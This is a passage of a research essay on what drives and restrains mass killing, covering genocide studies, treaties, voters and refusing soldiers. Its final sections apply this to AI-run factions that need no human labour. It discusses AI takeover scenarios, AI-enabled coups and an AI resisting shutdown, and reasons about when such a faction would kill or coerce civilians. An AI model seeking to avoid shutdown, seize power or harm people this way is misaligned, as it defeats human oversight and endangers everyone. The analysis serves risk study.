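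Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Her examples include strict Marxism-Leninism, rigid anti-communism, government by Islamic law, doctrines of ethnic superiority, and secular nationalism that bars religious movements from politics.

Under leaders with such an ideology, the odds that a crisis would lead to genocide were about 2.5 times as high. In her model, the probability of genocide during a crisis is about 3 percent if a country has none of her six risk factors and 7 percent if it has only an exclusionary ideology. It is 90 percent if the country has all six. (The others are autocracy, past upheaval, an earlier genocide, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority and little foreign trade.)

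Harff's result for ideology was statistically weak. If ideology made no difference, a link at least this strong would still turn up by chance about 7 times in 100. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, also found that Harff had measured conditions at different points in different cases. She measured them a year before the killing began in the genocide cases, which was often long after the crisis had started, but around the start of the crisis in the others. When Hazlett repeated the analysis with all conditions measured in the year before the crisis, ideology multiplied the odds of genocide by about 3.7, and a link at least that strong would turn up by chance fewer than 2 times in 100. An earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer helped to predict genocide.

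If a regime held an exclusionary ideology before the crisis began, it is harder to dismiss that ideology as an excuse its leaders invented to justify what they did later.

Two weaknesses remain. Harff treated hate propaganda as one sign that a government intended to destroy a group, so she was more likely to classify killings as genocide when the regime had an exclusionary ideology. Hazlett set out to improve forecasts, and he warns against reading his results as proof of what causes genocide.

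Exclusionary ideologies are also much more common than genocides. Harff codes East Germany, Saudi Arabia, and, until the 1980s, Taiwan and South Korea as having such ideologies, but none of these countries appears in her list of genocides. All but one of the 37 episodes on that list took place during or just after a violent political upheaval, so an exclusionary ideology seldom leads to genocide in a stable country.

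Genocide may not require an exclusionary ideology, because political upheaval could take its place. *More Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2016) compared 139 cases, some with genocide and some without, to find combinations of conditions that are sufficient for it. One combination was an autocracy in which the ruling elite's ethnicity was a political issue, together with either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval.

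### Leaders without a hateful public

In *Final Solutions* (2004), Valentino argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of political or military leaders who see it as the best means to an important end. They need enough armed men to do the killing and a public that does not interfere, but the public does not have to hate the victims. Many countries with deep divisions never experience mass killing. Some of the worst killing took place within a single ethnic group. For example, most victims of the Khmer Rouge were Khmer, like their killers.

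Statistics on identity support him. Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found that ethnic or religious differences between the two sides did not explain which states targeted civilians in interstate wars. Harff found that a country's ethnic diversity had no effect on the risk of genocide during a crisis. Discrimination against minorities makes ethnic wars more likely, but it did not help her tell which wars would lead to genocide. The main exception is MacDonald's result for racial difference in colonial wars, which is less stable.

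These measures record differences between groups, but not what leaders think of those differences. About 100,000 Jews served in the German army in the First World War. In 1941, a different German government began to murder the Jews of Europe. The religious difference between Jews and other Germans was the same as before, but Germany's leaders now held different beliefs.

Valentino's argument therefore counts against public hatred as an explanation, but not against the beliefs of leaders. If a few people can start a mass killing, their beliefs matter a great deal, as would the values of an AI system if one were in charge. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, notes that Valentino himself traces some of leaders' goals to radical communist programmes and to racist or nationalist beliefs. For example, Stalin used mass violence to force peasants onto collective farms. A government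 that accepted private farming would not have had that conflict with them.

### Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire

The political scientist Scott Straus objected in *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) that theories of genocide paid too little attention to cases where it could have happened but did not. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), he therefore compared Rwanda and Sudan, where genocide took place, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which had similar risks but avoided it. He interviewed elites in the three countries that avoided genocide and relied on existing research for Sudan.

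He summarizes his findings in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Killing Campaigns*. Leaders are more willing to use mass violence, and the public to accept it, when they feel seriously threatened in a war. "Founding narratives", the stories leaders tell about whom the nation is for, influence how they respond to the threat. Some economies give leaders a reason to limit the violence.

The governments of Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire each faced rebels whom they identified with part of their own population. In Rwanda these were the Tutsi, and in Côte d'Ivoire they were northerners, many of them Muslim, and immigrants from neighbouring countries. Both countries had militias and media that stirred up hatred. But in Rwanda the government and its supporters killed at least half a million Tutsi in about 100 days in 1994, while about 3,000 people died in the worst phase of the Ivorian conflict,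 after the 2010 election, when both sides carried out killings.

Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire had very different founding narratives. Rwanda's first presidents came to power through a revolution against a Tutsi monarchy and presented the state as belonging to the Hutu majority. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who governed Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, described it as a country of many peoples and welcomed immigrants, who made up about a quarter of the population by 1998. In the 1990s his successor promoted *ivoirité*, a doctrine that cast doubt on whether northerners were real Ivorians, but it had to compete with Houphouët-Boigny's older idea of the country.

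A strategic account can explain much of the contrast without these narratives. Rwanda's rebels, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), came within about 30 kilometres of the capital in 1993 and attacked again in April 1994. In Côte d'Ivoire, French and UN troops kept the two armies apart for years, so the government had less reason to fear a sudden defeat. It also depended on cocoa, which immigrants and northerners helped to grow.

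The military threat also explains the timing better than ideology does. Rwanda's narrative was already in place in the early 1960s and stayed much the same afterwards, while the threat came and went. The government killed an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 Tutsi after exiles attacked the country in December 1963, according to Harff, but there were no large massacres between the mid-1970s and the RPF's invasion in October 1990.

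But the threat does not explain why Rwanda's leaders treated Tutsi infants in villages far from the front as part of the enemy. Killing them did nothing to stop the RPF, which won the war in July. Not all officials saw the Tutsi this way. On the first day, soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu who favoured sharing power. In the southern region of Butare, the prefect largely prevented massacres for almost two weeks, and they began in earnest only after the government dismissed him. The RPF was no greater threat to Butare that week than the week before, but the region's leadership had changed.

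Five countries are too few to show how much each factor contributes, and Straus knew how each crisis had ended when he identified its narrative. Côte d'Ivoire had both an inclusive narrative and an exclusionary one, *ivoirité*. If the conflict had ended in genocide, *ivoirité* would probably look like the decisive narrative today.

### Beliefs about what counts as a threat

Leader Maynard argues that mass killing is both strategic and ideological. In his account, leaders use it to gain security or win wars, but their ideology influences whom they see as dangerous and what they think will work. He defines ideology broadly, as a distinctive political worldview, which need not be a plan for a perfect society.

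He lists six beliefs that make mass killing look right and necessary: the civilians are a threat, they are guilty of serious crimes, they have nothing in common with the killers' own community, killing them is a soldier's duty, killing them will bring great benefits later, and there is no alternative. Leaders with such beliefs become dangerous in a crisis, and leaders without them almost always choose something less extreme.

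The Armenian genocide is one of his examples. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that Armenians would side with Russia, its enemy in the First World War, though most did not. Other European empires had similar fears about minorities but did not try to annihilate them. The Ottoman government was arguably in greater danger, because it had just lost a major battle to Russia and Allied troops were about to land at Gallipoli. But this danger does not explain why it deported women and children from towns hundreds of kilometres from any front.

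Leader Maynard also studies the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan because it seems to need no ideological explanation. The desperation theory explains well when the Allies turned to bombing cities, but they also had to believe that bombing would help them win. Leader Maynard argues that the ideas behind the bombing were much older than the campaign. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's air force in the 1920s, had claimed in 1919, with little evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. Equally desperate leaders who thought bombing would only make the enemy more determined could have chosen something else.

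According to Leader Maynard, most perpetrators believe the official reasons only in part, and some do not believe them at all but go along because their superiors and colleagues act on them. Ideology may therefore still have played a part even when a killer wanted promotion or feared his comrades' contempt.

Under the broad definition, ideology is a worldview, and every government has one, so finding an ideology behind every mass killing is unsurprising. The narrower claim about the six beliefs is easier to test, but all four of Leader Maynard's main cases ended in mass killing, so they cannot show how often leaders with the same beliefs get through a crisis without it.

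### Hatred that comes after the decision

In Downes's account, dehumanizing language often follows the decision to target civilians and helps leaders justify it. Hatred of the Japanese was already intense in the United States in 1942, so it cannot explain why the air force waited until March 1945 to burn Tokyo.

In Rwanda, extremist propaganda came before the genocide. In December 1990, two months after the RPF invaded, the newspaper *Kangura* printed the "Hutu Ten Commandments", one of which told Hutu to stop having mercy on the Tutsi. The genocide began more than three years later, so the propaganda cannot have been an excuse made up afterwards, though the invasion had given extremists an audience.

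People can also spread a story as a pretext while those who hear it sincerely believe it. In Myanmar, where the army drove out most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017, a village administrator called Muslims violent and said they were unwelcome. Leader Maynard reports that the administrator had never met a Muslim and was grateful for what he took to be the truth on Facebook. He evidently believed such stories, though the people who spread them may not have.

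### Cause, condition or justification

The evidence is strongest that ideology affects how leaders respond to a military threat. The theory of guerrilla war predicts that an army will attack the people who support its enemy, but leaders first have to decide who those people are, as Rwanda's leaders did when they decided that all Tutsi supported the enemy.

In a few cases ideology looks more like a separate cause. The Khmer Rouge singled out the Cham, a Muslim minority that Harff says posed no obvious threat to them. Germany murdered Jews whose labour it badly needed. Leader Maynard would reply that the Nazis thought they were defending Germany against a Jewish world conspiracy. They did think so, but the conspiracy existed only in their ideology. Without it they would have had no security problem to solve, so it makes little sense to call the ideology a mere condition for a strategic cause.

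Leaders also use ideology to justify decisions they have already made. Hazlett's result and the sequence in Rwanda suggest that this is not its only role. It is still unclear how often justification is its main role, because the statistical studies record a regime's official doctrine and not what its leaders privately believed.

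## Restraints on killing and their dependence on human cooperation

Leaders who believe that killing civilians is necessary may still hold back if other people can punish them for it or refuse to help. Treaties, foreign governments, voters, local civilians and soldiers can all restrain them, though some have a much better record than others. Some of these restraints also depend more than others on the killer's need for people, and a faction that used machines instead of workers and soldiers would escape those more easily.

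### Treaties

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 forbade armies to bombard undefended towns. The fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in enemy hands, and a protocol added in 1977 bans attacks on civilians. No police force enforces these treaties, but they can still influence a government through the rules its officers learn, through courts, or through reciprocity, where each side spares the other's civilians as long as the other does the same.

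The study of interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 that found more killing in wars of attrition also found no evidence that signatories to the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-signatories. The same was true of democracies that had signed, and of wars in which both sides had signed, where reciprocity should work best.

The best objection to the study's finding of no effect is that the treaties contained few clear rules on bombing from the air for most of the period. Governments may also sign mainly the treaties they expect to keep, but that would make treaties look more effective than they are, so it can't explain the finding. Every state has now ratified the 1949 conventions, so newer data can't settle the question by comparing states that ratified them with states that did not.

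The political scientist James Morrow found in 2007 that states obeyed the rules on protecting civilians less than most other laws of war, such as the ban on chemical weapons. One reason he gives is that a government can lock up its chemical weapons, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian against orders. Automated weapons might reduce this difference, since a government that wanted to obey the law would have fewer soldiers to control.

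Hathaway argues in *War Unbound* (2024) that the laws of war still press armies to limit civilian deaths, even though the wars in Gaza and Ukraine have damaged those laws. Israel and Russia both insist that their strikes are lawful, which they would have little reason to do if nobody cared. But a legal justification is easy to give, and it does not show that either army killed fewer people than it would have without the law.

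Reciprocity can restrain factions that need no human workers or soldiers, but only if each side fears for its own civilians. It would not restrain a faction that had no civilians or did not care about them.

### Foreign governments

Whether a state's partners have ratified a treaty against targeting civilians may matter more than whether the state itself has. Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, examined all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They found that states killed fewer civilians when countries that had ratified such treaties were stronger among their allies and trading partners. They think governments hold back because they expect these partners to punish them. An earlier article, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, makes a similar argument about pressure from democracies.

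States with many such partners may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be richer and have more to lose from a long war. Ratification is also a poor guide to whether a country will punish anyone. China and India are both parties to the Geneva Conventions, and both bought far more Russian oil after 2022, while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities.

El Salvador's civil war shows that this pressure can work but is unreliable. In December 1981 the army massacred around 1,000 people in and around the village of El Mozote. American officials played down the reports, and the United States kept sending aid. Two years later Vice President George Bush told the country's leaders in San Salvador that American support depended on curbing the death squads, which had close links to the security forces. Death-squad killings fell markedly in the following months. The army had needed American weapons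 throughout the war, but this restrained it only once Washington made its support conditional.

Foreign governments can also make killing easier. UN experts have said there are credible reports that the United Arab Emirates sent weapons to the RSF, the force that later carried out the massacre in El Fasher. The Emirates deny sending weapons.

Foreign pressure can restrain a state from killing civilians only if that state needs other countries. A state that automated its whole economy would still be open to pressure if it had to import chips, minerals or fuel. But foreign governments often act because their own voters, journalists and courts demand it. If those governments also stopped depending on their citizens, they might lose interest in punishing such killings.

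### Voters

Elections can restrain killing if voters object to atrocities, or encourage it if voters mainly want to win with few losses on their own side. Downes (2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in an interstate war. The study that found no effect of treaties, which covered the same years, also found no effect of regime type.

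Downes asked whether a state had killed more than 50,000 enemy civilians in an interstate war, while the other team estimated how many civilians each state had killed. Few states have passed Downes's threshold, and the democracies among them are mainly Britain and the United States, which had the navies and bombers to do it. A few campaigns by these two countries could therefore produce his result even if democracies in general kill no more civilians than other states.

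Rudolph Rummel reached the opposite conclusion, that democracies kill far fewer people. He included governments' killing of their own citizens, in peace as well as war. Autocracy is also one of Harff's risk factors for genocide, which usually happens inside a country. The results are compatible if elections protect mainly the people who can vote. Enemy civilians cannot vote, and neither can some of the people a democracy rules. In the 1850s, California's elected legislature authorized more than a million dollars for militia campaigns that killed Native Californians, who could not vote.

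Surveys also suggest that voters will accept enormous numbers of deaths abroad. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which invading the country would lead to 20,000 American deaths. A clear majority approved of avoiding the invasion by launching a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. People might answer differently in a real war, but Downes's results give little reason to expect that.

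Voters without jobs can still restrain a government if it cannot cancel or ignore elections. It is less certain that such elections would survive if the government no longer needed the voters for anything else.

### Local civilians and legitimacy

Armed groups often hold back from killing civilians because they want people's support. Stanton argues in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016) that governments and rebels decide whether to target civilians by considering how audiences at home and abroad are likely to respond. Many largely avoid doing so, partly to win diplomatic support. Stanton bases this on data on civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and on case studies of conflicts in Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Indonesia, Sudan, Turkey and Uganda.

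Rebels who hope to govern a recognized state have a particular reason to look respectable. Fazal (2017), in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*, gives the example of the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria that had Western support against the Islamic State. During the battle for the town of Kobane in 2015, the YPG publicly condemned the Islamic State for targeting civilians. That October, Amnesty International accused the YPG of demolishing villages it had captured, an accusation the YPG rejected. A group can condemn its enemy's crimes without showing restraint itself, so data on what groups did are better evidence of restraint than their statements.

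Foreign support can weaken restraint if it comes as weapons and money. In 2014 Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood found that rebels with foreign sponsors abused civilians more, as Weinstein would expect of well-supplied groups. Rebels sponsored by democracies with strong human rights lobbies were an exception.

Even where armed groups need civilians, those civilians judge some groups more harshly than others. Jason Lyall and two colleagues surveyed men in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan in 2011. Men harmed by Western forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, whereas harm by the Taliban did little to increase support for Western forces. An army of outsiders therefore loses more support by killing civilians than local fighters do.

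Armed groups that rely on villagers for food, recruits and tips have a reason not to kill them. Of all the restraints, this one depends most directly on needing people. A group that fought with drones and got its information from satellites and phone intercepts could manage without the villagers' help. It might still want foreign recognition, which could give it another reason to spare them.

### Soldiers who refuse and witnesses who talk

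Orders to kill civilians have to pass through people who can disobey them. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Some of the soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He got the villagers out, and his radio reports helped end the killing.

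The army covered up the My Lai massacre for more than a year. It became public in November 1969 largely because Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, had collected accounts from men who were there and written to members of Congress. Newspapers then printed photographs that an army photographer had taken with his own camera.

Most people who receive such orders obey them. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men arrived at Józefów, in occupied Poland, to murder the town's Jews. Its commander, visibly upset, said the older men could step out if they did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen did so at first. Others later asked to be excused or slipped away, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent avoided shooting. The rest killed some 1,500 people.

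In later operations, the organizers had the policemen mostly round people up and put them on trains, and left much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941 and worried about its effect on the shooters. The SS developed gas vans and later gas chambers partly to spare its own men. At Treblinka, about 30 Germans and 100 auxiliaries murdered more than 800,000 people, while forcing Jewish prisoners to do much of the work.

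Leaders can also replace people who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government arrested him and gave his army another commander. In June, troops killed at least several hundred people in the city, and that army did much of the shooting. In Syria, many soldiers deserted after 2011 because they did not want to fire on protesters, so the government relied more on militias and on units whose officers came from President Assad's religious minority. The armed thugs who did much of the killing in Bosnia and Rwanda served a similar purpose.

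Refusal therefore seldom stops a determined government, but it slows the killing, limits whom the government can trust with the work, and leaves witnesses. A Syrian military police photographer fled in 2013 with tens of thousands of pictures showing the bodies of more than 6,000 people who had died in detention. The public knows about Israel's Lavender system mainly because six intelligence officers described it to a journalist. An automated force would have fewer people who could smuggle out evidence or talk to journalists.

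### What automation could remove

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments treat people tolerably well largely because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and write and apply the laws. A government that takes its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate people or give them a say. If machines do the policing, officers can no longer refuse orders or let a hated government fall, and better surveillance could stop a revolt before it starts.

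All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each state would have reasons to automate, such as lower costs and officials who do not take bribes, and states that kept people in these roles might fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system obey its designers would not solve the problem.

Some writers call this prospect the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because those people produce income or can threaten the organizations' power, and that advanced AI could remove both reasons. They think this would be worse than the effect of oil, because a government with oil still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil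 runs out.

People who stage coups have always needed others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials involved, so that a much smaller group could seize power. This would be especially likely if someone built the systems to be openly or secretly loyal to one leader, or kept the most capable ones for himself. By the same reasoning, a leader who could take over a country without soldiers' consent would not need their consent to kill civilians.

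These arguments are persuasive about the direction of change, but they can make dependence on people seem more protective than it has been. All the mass killings since 1816 that scholars have studied happened while governments needed human soldiers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge past atrocities, but point out that those regimes still relied on people and would eventually have collapsed if they had failed to meet basic needs. The prospect of eventual collapse did little to protect the victims of the Khmer Rouge regime, which fell only when Vietnam's army invaded.

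*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption matters because people would lose their jobs and much of their income long before machines could do everything. They might use their remaining influence to slow or tax automation, and riots, strikes or a financial crash could interrupt it even if nobody intended that.

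### Oil states that look after their citizens

States that live off oil already need relatively little from their people, and some treat them far better than others. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had natural resource income of slightly over 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

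Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s Oman's rulers were fighting a left-wing movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used schools and hospitals to win over its potential supporters. Oil-rich countries that faced such a threat had higher secondary school enrolment over the following 15 years than those that did not, by 15 percentage points. Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own state.

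The finding shows that rulers may look after people whose work they do not need. It is less reassuring about AI, because the rulers in this account feared a revolt. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose welfare over repression partly because soldiers may defect, and machines would remove that risk. They also expect welfare programmes to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around, but this protects the programmes only if opponents can resist the cuts.

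Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it discovered oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. Oil's effect on democracy also depends on who controls the income. Researchers who re-examined data going back to 1800 found that oil hindered democracy only from about 1980, after governments had taken over income that used to go to foreign companies. If private companies kept most of the profits from AI, governments might still depend on other taxpayers, but the companies could become the greater danger.

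Treating people badly is also very different from killing them. Equatorial Guinea's worst massacres took place in the 1970s, under the president whom the current one overthrew, when the country did not yet live off oil and depended on cocoa and the people who picked it. Countries with oil have a somewhat higher estimated risk of mass killing, but this example gives reason to doubt that the need for labour is the main thing that keeps people alive.

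### Property and votes without jobs

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain well off without work, perhaps by owning shares in automated companies or receiving a basic income from the state. But they would have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a harsher scenario, people cannot compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs.

Pensioners already live mainly on income from others' work. More than a fifth of the European Union's population is over 65, and governments spend heavily on pensions because older people vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Few people would suggest that European governments are tempted to kill pensioners. But pensioners' children are the soldiers and taxpayers those governments rely on. A population in which nobody worked would have no such allies, except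 owners or officials who still cared about them.

Property and votes are also rights that a state grants and can take away. German Jews had both in 1932, but within a few years the Nazi government had taken away their vote and much of their property, while the economy still employed many of them. Work had not protected those rights, so losing work would not automatically end them. But a government that wanted to take them away would meet less resistance from people who could neither strike nor mutiny.

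### Robots that feel neither fear nor revenge

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers, because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and does not get angry when soldiers on its side die. He also suggested that robots could monitor the soldiers around them and report crimes. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian.

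The argument is strong for atrocities that soldiers start themselves. The company that attacked My Lai had lost men to mines and booby traps in the weeks before, and many of its soldiers wanted revenge. The policemen at Józefów had lost nobody to the people they shot and were carrying out a policy, as were the crews that burned Tokyo and the officials who cut the rations of Soviet prisoners. A robot with no feelings would not have started the killing at My Lai by itself, but it would have done nothing to prevent the other killings unless someone had designed it to refuse.

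Arkin wanted to give machines software that would block an attack if it broke the laws of war. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would restrain killing much better than human conscience, which moved only a dozen men at Józefów to step out before the massacre. Davidson and his co-authors similarly recommend that military AI systems be unable to help with a coup.

Any of thousands of people may refuse an order to kill civilians, and a commander cannot prevent every refusal. A fleet of identical machines would all refuse or all obey, depending on software that a few people can change. A rule in that software against obeying unlawful orders would therefore protect civilians only as long as nobody with access wanted to remove it. The machines would also need to recognize an unlawful order, and they might be unable to if their operators labelled a column of refugees as an enemy convoy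 and supplied false data to match.

Machines could also record every target and command, which would give investigators far more evidence than the photographs from My Lai. But the army would own the records, so someone would still have to release them, and a court or parliament would need the power to demand them. Designers can build weapons that refuse some orders and record their use, but whether governments keep these features depends on the same foreign powers, voters and officials as the other restraints.

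### How much governments need people in 2026

No government is close to doing without people yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century. Taxes on companies made up about 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Much of the rest came from people's wages and spending.

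Businesses are adopting AI quickly but still employ people. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

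The effect on jobs is visible mainly among the young. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Society still depends heavily on human work, but these figures are a poor guide to how long that will last, because AI and its use are changing within months.

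Armies have automated some tasks more than others. In Ukraine, drones now cause most of the casualties, according to Ukrainian officials. People steer most of these drones, though some can guide themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots, which its soldiers controlled remotely.

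Yet both armies still need enormous numbers of people. In September 2025 President Putin said that more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were at the front. Drone units also need mechanics, drivers and factory workers. Drone operators could refuse to fire, although the Russian operators who hunted civilians in Kherson evidently did not.

An army without human soldiers would still depend on people who make its equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Relying on those chips would give a government a reason to keep TSMC's engineers alive and at work, but no reason to protect people anywhere else.

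## The drivers applied to AI-empowered factions that need no human labour

No faction has ever fought a war without human soldiers and workers, so any claim about how such a faction would treat civilians is an inference from wars between people. The inference is fairly safe for causes of killing that depend on something every faction at war would have, such as an enemy it wants to defeat, but much less safe for causes that depend on fear, anger or greed, because AI systems may have nothing like them.

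A faction that does not need people's work may still want to keep some people alive. In a human-led faction, such as a government with automated factories and an automated army, the leaders would still have relatives, supporters and perhaps voters among the citizens. They would value those people for reasons other than their work, and might care little about everyone else.

An AI-run faction would be a group of AI systems that controlled data centres, power stations and weapons. It would not need people's approval or act on their behalf, but it could still care about them to some degree, as many people care about wild animals.

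Some factions would fall in between. A company might serve a few hundred shareholders, or a president might leave so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could say who was in charge.

### Desperation when the casualties are machines

Automation weakens the fear of losing too many soldiers, which is one of the two fears behind desperation in Downes's account. A government that loses 10,000 drones can build more, and there are no bereaved families to question the war. If robots could have invaded Japan in 1945, American leaders would have had much less reason to burn its cities.

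The fear of defeat would remain. A faction could still run out of chips, fuel or factories, and its leaders could expect prison or death if they lost. AI systems might expect their enemies to switch them off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI system far more capable than people would have a strong incentive to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

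The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects automation to lead to more attacks on civilians, for a reason other than desperation. If robots fight robots, the losing side loses only equipment, so it can reject the winner's demands and build more robots. The winner must then occupy the country or hurt it more painfully, and the obvious way to do that is to kill people. The loser has a similar incentive, since it cannot beat the winner's machines but may be able to harm the winner's population.

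Gartzke thinks the same would happen if only one side had robots. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia. A Somali militia that faced only machines would have had no American soldiers to kill, and could have put pressure on the United States only by attacking its civilians or its allies.

Gartzke admits that no past war was fought without human combatants. His main historical example is the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan, which shows that technology meant to save soldiers' lives can lead to many civilian deaths. But millions of soldiers fought in that war, so it does not show what happens when there are none.

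His argument also depends on the machines being cheap compared with what is at stake. A faction that had put most of its wealth into a few enormous data centres might give in once it lost them, without its enemy having to attack a city. Gartzke suggests that some automated forces could become too valuable to risk in battle, as the British and German fleets were for much of the First World War. He thinks this might deter war or bring human soldiers back to the battlefield.

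Gartzke also writes about societies that automate their armies to protect their people. Because these societies care about their people, an enemy can coerce them by killing civilians. Killing the people who lived near an AI-run faction's data centres would put no pressure on the faction if it did not care about those people. Two AI-run factions at war with each other would have no reason to use this strategy.

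An AI-run faction fighting a human-led one would have strong reasons to kill civilians to coerce its enemy. It could kill people in one city to make a government hand over another, and it would have no population of its own to protect from retaliation. But it would need to keep most of its potential victims alive, because a government that expects its people to die anyway has no reason to give in.

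### Land that no longer needs settlers

Machines need land for mines, solar panels, data centres and power lines. Gartzke argues that rich states lost interest in conquest partly because occupying a hostile country takes so many soldiers, and partly because it became cheaper to buy what they needed. Robots that could patrol streets cheaply might make conquest attractive again, for example to seize resources or keep them from a rival.

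An automated army would not necessarily remove the inhabitants of land it annexed. Annexation has been most dangerous for people whom the new rulers expected to resist indefinitely, and cheap policing would make such people easier to rule. Armies have also expelled or killed inhabitants partly to stop an enemy from raising new soldiers. Gartzke expects this motive to weaken, because if the enemy's strength lies in its factories, the victor gains more by capturing or destroying those.

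But the annexing faction would lose less by removing people, because machines could start work in an empty province at once. The faction would give up neither output nor security.

Human-led factions might still send settlers for nationalist reasons. These factions could ignore inhabitants who demanded a vote on who should govern them, but it would be harder to ignore a neighbouring state that backed the demand with its own robot army.

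An AI-run faction would have no electorate for newcomers to join. It might see the inhabitants of land it wanted mainly as obstacles. Their farms take up far more land than their houses, and people who lose their farmland can starve even if no one attacks them. The faction could prevent this by building elsewhere or supplying food, if it gave their survival any weight.

It might also fear what people could do later. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. An annexing army that expels farmers because their sons may rebel reasons in much the same way, although the AI would fear engineers building a rival rather than an uprising.

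This is a weaker reason for killing everyone than it may seem. Few people could build a superintelligence, and none could do it without advanced chips, which the faction could confiscate. A commenter under Soares's post also argued that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. The argument holds for a faction securely in power, but one still fighting a war might have no machines to spare as guards.

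### Rebels against an automated army

People who can't defeat a robot army in battle can still cut its cables, blow up electrical substations and tell its enemies where its factories are. However good their weapons are, these saboteurs need food and somewhere to sleep, so the army has the usual reason to attack the civilians who feed and hide them.

But rebels might also rely on machines. If drones and hacked computers did most of their fighting, burning villages would hardly weaken them. An army might weaken them more by cutting off a region's electricity and internet, which could also stop its water pumps and kill hospital patients.

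Armies can use surveillance to find individual rebels instead of attacking whole villages. Armies have already used AI to help select people to kill, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* describes this happening in Gaza. Machines could do much of the work that makes selective violence difficult, so an automated army could more often spare the rebels' neighbours.

A human-led faction might spare civilians because it needs their cooperation after the war or fears the reaction of its own citizens. An AI-run faction would have neither reason, but it might still avoid indiscriminate killing because this can drive more people to join the rebels. Better surveillance would make new recruits less of a worry, so it would weaken this reason for restraint while also reducing the need for massacres.

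Rebels would also respond to surveillance. Gartzke expects the weaker side in such a war to hide its fighters in crowded cities, where an automated army would have more trouble using its advantages. This would put more civilians in the line of fire, even if the army tried not to hit them.

*Draining the Sea* implies that people may be in the most danger while they can still defeat an automated faction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that the weaker AI systems are when they try to seize power, the more people they may have to kill to be sure of winning. But he adds that weak systems may also have a reason for restraint, since they might need human allies for a time.

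### People whose work is worthless

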